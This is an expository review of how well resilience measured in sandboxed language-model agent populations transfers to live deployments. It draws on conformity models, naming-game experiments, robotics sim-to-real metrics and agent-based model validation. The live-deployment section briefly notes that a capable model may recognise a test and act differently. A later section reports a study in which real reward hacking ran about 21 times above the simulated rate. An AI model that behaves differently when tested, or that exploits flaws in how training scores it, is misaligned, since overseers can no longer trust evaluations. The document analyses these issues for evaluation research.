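# Whether Resilience Measured in Sandboxed AI Agent Populations Predicts Live Behaviour

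## Resilience, sandboxes and live deployments

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its next action, such as sending a message, calling a software tool or placing an order. An agent population is a set of these agents whose actions affect one another. Most populations today are teams run by a single organisation, but agents with different owners have begun to interact on shared digital infrastructure, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals. Populations can fail in ways that a single agent cannot. For example, an error can spread from one agent to the next, or agents can conform to a majority that arose by chance.

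Researchers study these failures in a sandbox, a closed test environment in which the experimenter chooses the agents, their tools and the shocks. A shock is any disturbance to the population, such as a false message, the loss of several agents, or one agent made to act against the rest. In a live deployment (or production deployment), the agents work on real tasks, with real users and real consequences. Few operators would let anyone disturb a live population on purpose, and nobody can rewind one and run it again without the disturbance, but researchers can do both in a sandbox.

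Resilience is a population's ability to return to a specified condition after a specified shock. Experimenters who measure it in a sandbox usually hope to use the estimate to predict resilience in a live deployment, which is called transfer. Successful transfer depends on the estimate's external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the original experiment.

### Resilience of what, to what

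In ecology, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argued in *From Metaphor to Measurement* that nobody can assess a system's resilience without specifying the configuration and the disturbances of interest. One of their cases is a lake that can stay either clear or turbid. Farm runoff washes phosphorus into the water, and phosphorus also builds up in the sediment over the years. When the sediment holds little phosphorus, the lake clears again after any influx. When it holds a great deal, the lake turns turbid from any starting point. At levels in between, the water clears only if the influx stays below a threshold. The same storm can therefore have no lasting effect in one decade and turn the lake turbid in another, and someone who sampled only the water would have little warning.

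Carpenter and colleagues also point out that bad conditions, such as polluted water and dictatorships, can be resilient. Similarly, an agent population that has settled on a wrong answer may return to it after every correction. A claim that a population is resilient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a condition, a shock and a time limit. A complete claim would be that, after one agent posts a false price, at least nine in ten agents quote the correct price again within twenty rounds. A prediction about a live deployment has to keep the same condition, shock and time limit.

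### Three measures

Even when people agree on the condition and the shock, they use "resilience" to mean different measures. One is the recovery rate, the speed at which a small displacement shrinks. Its inverse is the return time, and over each return time the displacement falls to about 37% (1/e) of its size or less. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that the return time generally grows to infinity as a system approaches the point where its resting state stops being stable.

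The largest survivable shock is the size of disturbance beyond which the population no longer recovers. Carpenter and colleagues trace this measure to the ecologist C. S. Holling and contrast it with how quickly a system recovers, the measure favoured by another ecologist, Stuart Pimm. A closely related measure for agent populations is the critical mass, the smallest share of agents that must be committed to an alternative for the whole population to adopt it. *Indirect tipping* (2026) estimated the critical mass for populations of several language models.

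A third approach is to run the system many times with randomly drawn shocks, including large ones, and report the fraction of runs that recover. Schultz (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, calls this fraction basin stability. Estimating it takes little computation even for complicated systems, but the result depends on which shocks can be drawn. It can also depend on when observation stops, so *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) counts only starting points from which the system returns within a set time.

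An average over runs or agents can hide those that never recovered. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a study of language-model populations under adversarial pressure, found that the average returned to its forecast range under every remedy tried, while individual recovery remained incomplete. Return time and distance to the threshold, even when measured together, also don't fully determine how a system will respond to a change. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) presents two equations that match on both measures and shows that an equally small change to each can leave them behaving in qualitatively different ways.

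### A population choosing between two options

In a small model that illustrates the measures, each agent backs option A, counted as +1, or option B, counted as −1, and m is the average of these values. An even split gives m = 0, and m = 1 when every agent backs A. At each step, one randomly chosen agent receives a list of what all the others back and chooses again.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, ran this process with models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, using meaningless option names so that neither option had any merit. For nine of the ten models whose responses they plotted, the probability of choosing A closely followed

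P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. (The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo.) The number β is the conformity strength, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin. At high β even a slim majority decides its choice.

The equation for the whole population follows from this curve. An agent that has just chosen has an expected opinion of P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm). Let one unit of time be the time in which each agent chooses once on average. In a short interval dt, a fraction dt of the agents then drop an old opinion, worth m on average, and take up a new one, worth tanh(βm) on average. So

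dm/dt = −m + tanh(βm).

This is a mean-field model, which describes a very large population where each agent responds to the population's average state. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, and *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) derives a similar one for language-model agents that interact in pairs. Itkin (2026) shows in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that replacing the agents with their average works well when every agent reacts to the same population-wide figure, but that the error may persist in even the largest populations when agents react only to their neighbours.

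Near an even split, m is small and tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so the equation reduces to dm/dt = −(1 − β)m. A small lean towards one option therefore decays as e^(−(1−β)t), and the recovery rate is 1 − β. For β = 0.8, the rate is 0.2 and the return time is 5, so each agent has to choose about five times before the lean falls to 37% of its size. By then, a hundred agents that started at 55 to 45 would on average be split about 52 to 48. Raising β to 0.9 makes the return time 10, and raising it to 0.95 makes it 20. An error of 0.05 in the sandbox's conformity strength can therefore put the return time off by a factor of two.

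Above β = 1 an even split no longer holds, and the population tips to one side. At β = 1.5 it settles with about 93 agents in 100 on the same option. Small displacements from that majority fade quickly, with a return time of about 1.7, but a one-off shock that flips more than about 43 of the 100 agents sends the population to the other option. If the dissenters never change their minds, the same equation with a fixed minority added gives a critical mass of only about 9 agents in 100. If the shock instead sets m to a random value between −1 and 1, half the runs return to the original majority.

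The population with β = 0.8, by contrast, has an even split as its resting condition. In the model it recovers from every one-off shock, but it takes about three times as long as the other population to recover from a small one. Which of the two is more resilient depends on the measure, and a forecast that switches measures can be wrong even if the sandbox copied the live population perfectly.

The equation also leaves out chance. With 50 agents and β = 0.8, random choices alone typically move m almost 0.3 away from zero, so an experimenter could not detect a shock of 0.1 from a single run. To measure its effect, the experimenter has to compare disturbed runs with undisturbed ones that started from the same state.

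### One sandbox measurement

Saab and Abdallah (July 2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*. Their agents run on models with 1.1 to 32 billion parameters and play a naming game, mostly in groups of ten. In each round, a controller pairs up agents, every agent picks a label from a list of meaningless syllables such as "sol" and "vel", and a pair earns a point if its labels match. An agent's prompt includes at most its last few encounters and no tally of the whole group, so the two-option equation does not apply directly. The condition of interest is consensus, a round in which all agents pick the same label.

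The researchers continued each run twice from a state of consensus, once without interference and once after forcing a single agent to pick a rival label one time. Because the models' weights are open, they could also read the probability that each agent gave to every label, and they used these probabilities to sort the starting states into two types. The agents' preferences formed one connected cluster in "clean" states but fell into separate clusters in "residual" states, even though all the agents picked the same label.

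| Starting state | States tested | Undisturbed runs that left consensus at some point | Undisturbed runs in consensus at the end | Mean rounds of disagreement added by the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73 | 7 | 72 | 1.08 |
| Residual | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1.25 |

Recovery was typically immediate, and no population switched to the rival label. The forced choice presumably breaks consensus for one round by itself, which would account for nearly all of the 1.08. Five of the eight residual populations lost consensus even in the undisturbed copies, so without these controls a reader could easily have blamed the dissenter. Eight states are too few to tell 1.25 from 1.08. Saab and Abdallah treat the hidden disagreement as a warning sign but do not claim that it amplifies shocks.

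This result concerns how well consensus on an arbitrary label recovers after one agent makes one dissenting choice. The recovery appears to be too fast to measure precisely in a game played in whole rounds. The result doesn't provide an estimate of the largest shock the consensus could survive.

In a harsher experiment in the same study, Saab and Abdallah gave groups of ten Qwen2.5 agents, with either 14 or 32 billion parameters, ten rounds of artificial evidence for one label. For the next ten rounds they planted a conflicting record in the histories of 10%, 30% or 50% of the agents, and then tracked recovery for 80 rounds. When the conflicting record was the most recent one, all 36 populations lost consensus. When it was the oldest, 10 of the 18 populations of the smaller model lost consensus, and none of the larger model's did. Yet all 84 runs, including 12 undisturbed controls, ended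 in stable consensus on the original label. The largest shock these populations can recover from is therefore larger than any they tried. If the runs are treated as independent draws from a single set of conditions, recovery in all 72 disturbed runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%.

For the smaller model, the shock test was a poor predictor of behaviour even in another laboratory experiment. The 14-billion-parameter model passed the shock test without a single failure. But in ordinary games, where agents reached consensus through their own encounters, Saab and Abdallah found that its populations left consensus in all 72 matched runs, about 33 times per run on average, and none held it through the last 20 rounds. The two experiments differed in how the agents came to agree and in what their histories contained, and those differences were enough to change the result.

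### From the sandbox to the live population

A live deployment may hold thousands or millions of agents where the sandbox held ten. Its agents run on a mix of models from several developers, in proportions that no experimenter set. Developers replace those models with new versions while the deployment is running, so the population someone tested may no longer exist a few months later. The agents handle real money and real work instead of points in a game, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. People also take part, and they correct the agents, exploit them or switch them off.

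Funders are seeking research on this gap. In June 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced the joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It offers $10 million in grants of up to $1 million each. Under the heading of external validity, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* asks for "a principled characterisation of the deployment conditions" in which conclusions from simulation can and cannot be trusted. It also invites methods for checking sandboxes against data from real deployments. The full text, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also asks for models that predict how a population's volatility changes with its size, diversity and pattern of contacts among agents.

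## Predicting the number, the ranking or the verdict

A sandbox estimate can support three kinds of claim about a live deployment. The first is a number, such as a live recovery rate of 0.2. The second is a ranking, such as that design A is more resilient than design B. A design here means a population's models, prompts and rules for who talks to whom. The third is a verdict on whether the live population will recover at all.

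Exact numbers would also give the right ranking and verdict, but no estimate is exact, and even a small error can leave some of the three right and others wrong. The invented recovery rates below show how. A negative rate means the population drifts away from its original condition after a small shock. A predicted number counts as right if it is within 0.05 of the live value.

| Sandbox rates (A, B) | Live rates (A, B) | Number | Ranking | Verdict |
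|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.01 | −0.01, 0.02 | Right | Wrong | Wrong for A |
| 0.50, 0.20 | 0.20, −0.10 | Wrong | Right | Wrong for B |
| 0.50, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.40 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Someone choosing between two designs needs only the ranking, and someone deciding whether to launch needs the verdict. The number matters for decisions such as how long to suspend trading after a fault.

### Two measures of agreement

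Robotics offers good evidence on how often each claim holds, because its researchers routinely score the same control programs in simulation and on a real robot. Such a program, called a policy, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its score is usually the share of trials in which the robot completes the task.

The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If S_i is the simulated score of policy i, R_i is its real score, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages, then

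r = Σ(S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √[Σ(S_i − S̄)² · Σ(R_i − R̄)²].

It equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), along with a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER. For each pair of policies, the violation V_ij is zero if simulation puts them in the right order. Otherwise it is the gap between their real scores, |R_i − R_j|. MMRV takes the largest violation for each of the N policies and averages these:

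MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V_ij.

Both measures work just as well for agent populations. Suppose three designs recover in 90%, 60% and 50% of live trials, and three sandboxes give the following estimates.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live result | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | | |
| Sandbox that swaps B and C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Sandbox that swaps A and B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
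| Sandbox that is 40 points too low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the sandbox that swaps B and C, the scores differ from their average by 0.233, −0.167 and −0.067, and the live scores differ from theirs by 0.233, −0.067 and −0.167. The products of these differences add up to 0.077 and the squares in each set add up to 0.087, so r = 0.077/0.087 = 0.88. Only B and C are in the wrong order, and their live scores are 0.1 apart. The largest violation is therefore 0 for A and 0.1 for each of B and C, and the average of the three is 0.07.

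The sandbox that swaps A and B also makes one mistake, but it is a worse one because those designs are 0.3 apart. Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, is 0.5 for both sandboxes, so it can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues proposed MMRV for this reason.

The last sandbox scores perfectly on both measures even though every number is off by 40 points. If the operator requires recovery in at least half of trials, all three designs pass live, but only A passes in that sandbox. So a high r and a low MMRV are evidence that a sandbox ranks designs correctly, but little evidence that its numbers or verdicts are right.

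MMRV also has a weakness when the live scores are close together. If they were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, a sandbox that ranked the designs in exactly the reverse order would still have an MMRV below 0.02. A low value is therefore good evidence that the sandbox ranks designs well only when the live scores are well spread out.

### Good rankings from wrong numbers

Li and colleagues aimed for a strong correlation between simulated and real relative performance, and said they were not trying to reproduce real behaviour one to one. They tuned the simulated arm until replayed commands moved it along the real arm's path, placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched colours and textures. Across six policies and three kinds of task, r averaged 0.924 and MMRV 0.056. Averaging over scenes with randomly altered appearance, a form of domain randomization, did worse (r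 = 0.778, MMRV = 0.143).

Their tests of disturbances are the most relevant to resilience. When they changed the table's surface, real success fell on average by 4% for new solid colours and 25% for new patterns, compared with 2% and 24% in simulation. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was also unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's arm. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than a rival policy. The simulator had predicted the response to a disturbance before anyone tried it on the real robot, which is stronger evidence than a correlation computed afterwards.

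A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give biased estimates of their success rates. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a robot's workspace from a short video and compared three policies on two tasks. Simulated and real success had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was zero on both tasks, meaning the simulated rankings matched the real ones. Yet simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, except for one policy on one task, where they were equal. With only three policies, a simulator unrelated to reality would rank them correctly by chance one time in six, and on two separate tasks one time in 36. The size of the bias is also uncertain, because with 15 trials per policy and task, a gap of 7 to 14 points amounts to one or two trials.

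Simulators can also overestimate real performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly above the real ones, again with strong correlations. An operator therefore can't assume that a sandbox will underestimate live resilience.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger error, with simulated success rates off by 31 percentage points on average. It compared two policies in each of nine combinations of scene and task, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. The policy that did better in simulation also did better in the real trials in eight of the nine combinations, a result coin tosses would match or beat about 2% of the time.

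In the one wrong ranking, the two policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. The simulator was almost exactly right about the first policy but greatly overestimated the second, and an error that large reverses the ranking unless the real gap is also large. However, the real rates came from eight and seven successes, so the real trials hardly established which policy was better.

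Larger comparisons give similar correlations. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of policy on seven tasks and found a mean r of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of training robots from videos of people, on four tasks, and found an r of 0.894 and an average MMRV of 0.06. MMRV varied widely between those tasks. It was zero for putting a mug on a plate but 0.171 for stacking bowls, where small errors in contact and alignment matter more.

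### What raises and lowers agreement

A simulator that predicts real results well for one set of policies and disturbances may not do so for another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent policies in three simulators and on a real robot, with nine tasks and four kinds of disturbance. Each combination of policy, task and disturbance had 20 simulated trials and five real ones. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results.

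| Simulator | Changed appearance | Changed layout | Reworded instructions | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed, but was unrelated to it when the appearance changed. With five policies these figures are noisy, but they suggest that a sandbox's ability to rank designs has to be checked separately for each kind of shock. SIMPLER's Pearson correlation averaged 0.40, compared with 0.924 in its original study. The policies, tasks and robot had all changed, so it's hard to say which caused the drop.

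The simulators that ranked policies better also had more realistic shocks. On the real robot, new objects did the most damage, followed by changes of layout, while changes of appearance did very little. REALM reproduced that pattern, but in VLA-Arena layout changes did by far the most damage. The equivalent check for an agent population is whether false messages and lost agents do damage in roughly the same proportions in the sandbox as they do live. Realistic shocks probably help a simulator rank policies correctly, but three simulators are too few to show this.

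Adapting the policies to the simulator also helped. Policies trained on real images may fail in simulation merely because the images look unfamiliar. After light extra training in REALM, the average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875 and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' sensitivity to different disturbances matched reality less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulator's scenes. Because the study compared these amounts using the same real trials, some of the advantage of ten may be due to chance.

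Adaptation may also explain some of the disagreements between studies. Ranawaka and colleagues ran their policies in a rival simulator, PolaRiS, and found a correlation more than 0.59 lower than in their own simulator. PolaRiS gives better correlations after light training on simulated data, but they skipped this training for both simulators.

*RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies with a public leaderboard of real results and found that the correlation also improved with more trials and more varied scenes. But running more simulations doesn't help when they carry no information about the real outcome. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which corrects simulated scores with a few real trials, reports a case where the correlation between paired simulated and real trials was about −0.05. The simulation did not capture the subtle variations in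 real performance, and extra simulations did not narrow the estimate at all.

Simulated rankings need to be compared with real results even when the simulation looks realistic. Nishizawa and colleagues damaged their reconstructed scenes and found that holes in the ceiling, which have no physical effect on the task, reversed one close ranking. They then used five image-quality scores to predict which rankings would be wrong. The best score was right in 32 of 45 cases, but assuming that every ranking was reliable would have been right in 35. Making a simulation only partly more realistic can also make its rankings less accurate. In Li and colleagues' drawer tasks, adding the real background and matching the drawer but not the robot's arm raised MMRV, a measure of ranking error, from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching the arm as well lowered it to 0.050.

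### Direction and rate in language models

Researchers at OpenAI made a similar comparison for single language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies in 20 categories, then counted it again in real traffic after the model's release.

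Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 84% of the time. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for one form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), the simulated rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

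Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and any method that reflects which are common will correlate well, so the correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.4 was the model whose results the researchers predicted before looking at them. For that model, simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. I think the comparison on those 11 is the better guide, because a forecast is most useful when something is about to change.

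Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agent populations rely heavily on tools, and their agents also interact with each other, which this single-reply method doesn't capture, so I expect their rates to be harder to predict.

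### Verdicts near a threshold

Whether a population recovers from a small shock depends only on the sign of the recovery rate, so this verdict is the easiest of the three claims to get right when the population is far from a threshold. In the two-option model, an even split recovers at the rate 1 − β. If β is 0.8 in the sandbox and 0.95 live, the return time is 5 in the sandbox and 20 live. The predicted return time is wrong by a factor of four, but the verdict that the population recovers is still correct.

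If the live value is 1.05, the rate is −0.05 and an even split no longer recovers. A small lean towards one option grows until about 69 agents in 100 back it. The change from 0.95 to 1.05 is smaller than the change from 0.8 to 0.95, but it reverses the verdict.

A verdict therefore needs a more precise measurement when β is closer to the threshold of 1. Suppose the sandbox measures β with a standard error of 0.05 and normally distributed errors. If the estimate is 0.95, there is roughly a 16% chance that β is above 1, compared with about 3 in 100,000 if the estimate is 0.8. These figures include only the sandbox's measurement error, and any difference between sandbox and live conditions adds further uncertainty.

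One might hope to allow for such differences by measuring how the result changes with conditions. If Q is the quantity of interest and c is a condition that differs by a small amount Δ in the live deployment, the linear approximation is

Q(c + Δ) ≈ Q(c) + Q′(c)Δ,

where Q′(c) is the slope, the change in Q per unit change in c. An experimenter can estimate it by running the sandbox at two nearby settings. If several conditions differ, each adds a term of its own.

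For the return time, Q = 1/(1 − β), and the slope is 1/(1 − β)², which is 25 at β = 0.8. The approximation then gives these predictions:

| Live β | Predicted return time | Return time in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.85 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 8.75 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 11.25 | Never returns |

The linear approximation is good for small changes but useless across the threshold, because the return time grows to infinity at β = 1. Extrapolating the recovery rate works better in this model, because 1 − β is linear in β and correctly gives −0.05. But nobody knows in advance whether a real population's recovery rate will change linearly with its size or model mix.

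Extrapolation also fails to predict the population's final state. Below β = 1 the final lean is zero for every β, so its slope is also zero. The linear approximation therefore predicts an even split at β = 1.05, where the model settles at 69 to 31. Measuring the final split more precisely below the threshold does not help predict the split above it.

A time limit on recovery creates another, lower threshold. Suppose a small lean must shrink to a tenth of its size within 20 units of time. Shrinking that much takes 2.3 return times, so the population fails the test once β exceeds about 0.885, well before the even split becomes unstable.

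Near a threshold, it makes sense to allow an answer other than yes or no. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that control smart homes. They replayed simulated scenarios on real devices and checked the results with independent physical measurements. Their concern was false clearances, in which an agent passes in simulation but fails in the home. They learned a risk profile from a set of measured trials and fixed it before the evaluation. The profile predicted failures on a path they had never measured physically, and it beat a simpler baseline in all eleven held-out sessions. Their procedure then clears the agent, abstains or escalates. The equivalent for the two-option model would be to withhold a verdict whenever the plausible range for β includes 1.

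### When there is only one live population

The comparison with robotics has a serious weakness. A robotics laboratory can put the cup back in its place and run the trial 20 times for each of several policies. A live agent population is often one of a kind, and nobody can return it to an earlier state to test a different design.

An operator with one live population has only one pair of scores, so neither r nor MMRV is meaningful. The operator can check a predicted number or verdict against whatever shocks happen to occur, but can't check a ranking, because the rejected design never runs live. Having many agents doesn't solve this, because if a thousand agents follow one another back to the right price, that counts as only one recovery.

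Even in robotics, studies have few methods to compare. Xiao and colleagues considered four methods per task too few for stable rank statistics, so they computed r over all 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling tasks this way means a simulator can achieve a high correlation just by correctly predicting which tasks are hard. Similarly, a sandbox could appear predictive because it distinguishes mild shocks from severe ones, yet be no use for choosing between designs.

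The analogy is much better for a company that runs separate copies of an agent team for hundreds of clients. It could randomly assign design A to some clients and design B to others, and compare how the teams recover from ordinary faults. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that live comparisons can be fair if the candidates face the same distribution of tasks, access rules, evaluator and budget, even when events unfold differently for each. But the teams must be separate, because if the clients' agents trade with one another, a failure in one team can spread to the next, and the company is then observing a single population.

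## When a simulated population is evidence about a real one

Before a launch, an operator has no live results to compare with the sandbox. The case for trusting a sandbox estimate then rests on an argument with three premises:

1. After a specified shock, the sandbox population returned to the specified condition in time.
2. The mechanism that brought it back also operates in the live deployment.
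3. Nothing else that affects recovery differs between the two populations, or the forecast adjusts for whatever does.

If all of these are true, the live population should recover from the same shock. But the sandbox experiment supports only the first. The other two are claims about the live deployment, so the operator needs separate evidence for them.

### Recovery that needs no behaviour

A sandbox population can recover for reasons that have nothing to do with its agents' decisions. Itkin found a similar problem in EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to consume. Researchers often cite EconAgent for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a published correlation of −0.918. But output in this simulation is almost exactly a linear function of the number of households that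 work, so it falls when unemployment rises, whatever the households decide. When Itkin replaced the decisions about work with coin tosses, the correlation was −0.998.

EconAgent also produces a Phillips curve, in which inflation is lower when unemployment is higher, and this result held up under the same scrutiny. The simulated market has no rule that ties wages directly to employment, and the curve disappeared when Itkin used households whose willingness to work did not rise with prices.

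Resilience tests need this check too. In the two-option model, agents that toss coins (β = 0) return to an even split five times as fast as agents with β = 0.8, even though they ignore the task and each other. If a sandbox resets a shared price list every round, prices will recover whatever the agents do. Experimenters can detect such cases by repeating the test with random agents. If the random agents recover just as well, the recovery is no evidence about the real agents' behaviour.

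The result may also hold only for the exact agents in the test. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. They suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning and checking whether the population still behaves the same way.

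### Different rules, same totals

Even when the agents' decisions produce the recovery, it may not be possible to tell how from the recovery rate alone. This is an old problem in agent-based modelling, which simulates a system by giving rules to its individual members. Different rules can produce the same totals. In the two-option model, for example, the "conformists" below choose once per unit of time and tend to follow the majority, while the "slow coin-tossers" ignore each other and choose only a fifth as often.

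| | Conformists | Slow coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity strength (β) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Return time after a small shock | 5 | 5 |
| Typical random lean among 50 undisturbed agents | About 0.3 | About 0.14 |
| Return time if β rises by 0.25 | Never returns | 6.7 |

After a small shock, both populations return to an even split along the same curve. If the live interface displays the majority view more prominently and raises β by 0.25 in either population, the conformists stop recovering, while the slow coin-tossers hardly change. An experimenter who had measured only the return time could not have predicted which would happen.

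One remedy, from ecology, is to test a model against several observed patterns at once (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005, *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*). In the example, the return time does not distinguish the two populations, but the random lean in undisturbed runs does.

A few patterns may be enough to distinguish between possible mechanisms. Itkin tried to reproduce EconAgent's Phillips correlation of about −0.62 with three mechanisms, and only one could reach it. Two mechanisms could produce a weaker correlation, but one more aggregate measurement distinguished them. However, this method can only choose among mechanisms that someone thought to try.

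Another remedy is to reproduce the result in an independent model. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues did this in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996) by comparing Axelrod's model of how culture spreads with a version built in a separate simulation called Sugarscape. They distinguished three levels of agreement between models: identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, and only the same relationships between quantities. A second sandbox built by another team can expose bugs and arbitrary choices, such as the order in which agents act. It is less likely to expose errors that both sandboxes share, and two sandboxes that run the same language model may share many.

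Economists have debated how far such methods can go. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) surveys how modellers test their simulations against data. An earlier working paper by Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta lists the core difficulties, two of which bear directly on resilience. One is over-parameterisation, where a model has so many adjustable settings that very different combinations fit the same data. The other concerns counterfactuals, since a model that fits what happened may still be wrong about what would have happened under other conditions.

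Windrum and colleagues saw strong similarities between agent-based modelling and econometrics, and considered borrowing validation techniques from econometrics. In *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Moss (2008) replied by comparing models at the theory-driven and evidence-driven ends of a spectrum and asking which criteria suit each. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017) report in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* that the techniques have since improved substantially. Counterfactuals remain a problem, however, because a resilience forecast is about a shock that has not yet happened. A sandbox that reproduces ordinary live activity may still get the response to that shock wrong.

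### Language-model populations compared with people

Language-model agents can reproduce a group's overall behaviour without reproducing how its individual members behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used such agents to repeat a large experiment in which people on a network played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 units each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. They tried nine open-weight models on a grid-shaped network of 625 agents and kept the one that came closest to the human results, a version of Llama 4.

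As in the human experiment, the agents' cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it was similar on the grid and on a more irregular network. On the grid, individual agents resembled individual people much less closely. People cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals, while the agents averaged 29% with a standard deviation of 7 points.

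The agents also followed different rules from the humans. The researchers measured how a player's chance of cooperating changed with the number of neighbours who had just cooperated. Among players on the grid who had just defected, the trend for agents was the opposite of the trend for humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human ones, but the rules still did not match.

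The researchers chose the model because it fit the group results on the grid, so its success there is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The irregular network was a fairer test. On that network, the agents cooperated in 31% of rounds, compared with 41% for people.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that group-level agreement between a simulated population and a real one may help forecast group outcomes under conditions close to those already tested. Predicting how individuals respond to an intervention also requires the simulation to have the right variety of individuals and the right decision rules. A shock is an intervention, so forecasting resilience requires this stronger match.

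However, their study used language models as stand-ins for people. A sandbox for an agent population can run the same programs as the live deployment, with the same models, prompts and tools, so the agents' decision rules should be the same at launch. The main doubts then concern the agents' surroundings and any human participants, who have to be replaced by simulated users.

Variety among agents matters most when behaviour spreads from one to the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this with a threshold model in 1978. Suppose each of 100 agents will repeat a false price once a certain number of others have done so, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 starts, the agent with threshold 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have repeated the false price. If the agent with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the spread would stop after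 a single agent, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Researchers often leave this variety unchecked. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 prominent simulation papers from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with a real-world benchmark. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those found less variety in their simulations than among people. Nine of the 21 papers studied questions that depend heavily on variety, such as tipping points, yet only four of these checked the variance.

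The review also describes contradictory findings about cooperation. One study found that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave opponents who defected up to 30% of the time, while another found that models could defect permanently after a betrayal. Wu and colleagues suggest that the differences in the studies' games, prompts and model versions may explain the conflict. If so, a result from one sandbox may not hold even in another sandbox.

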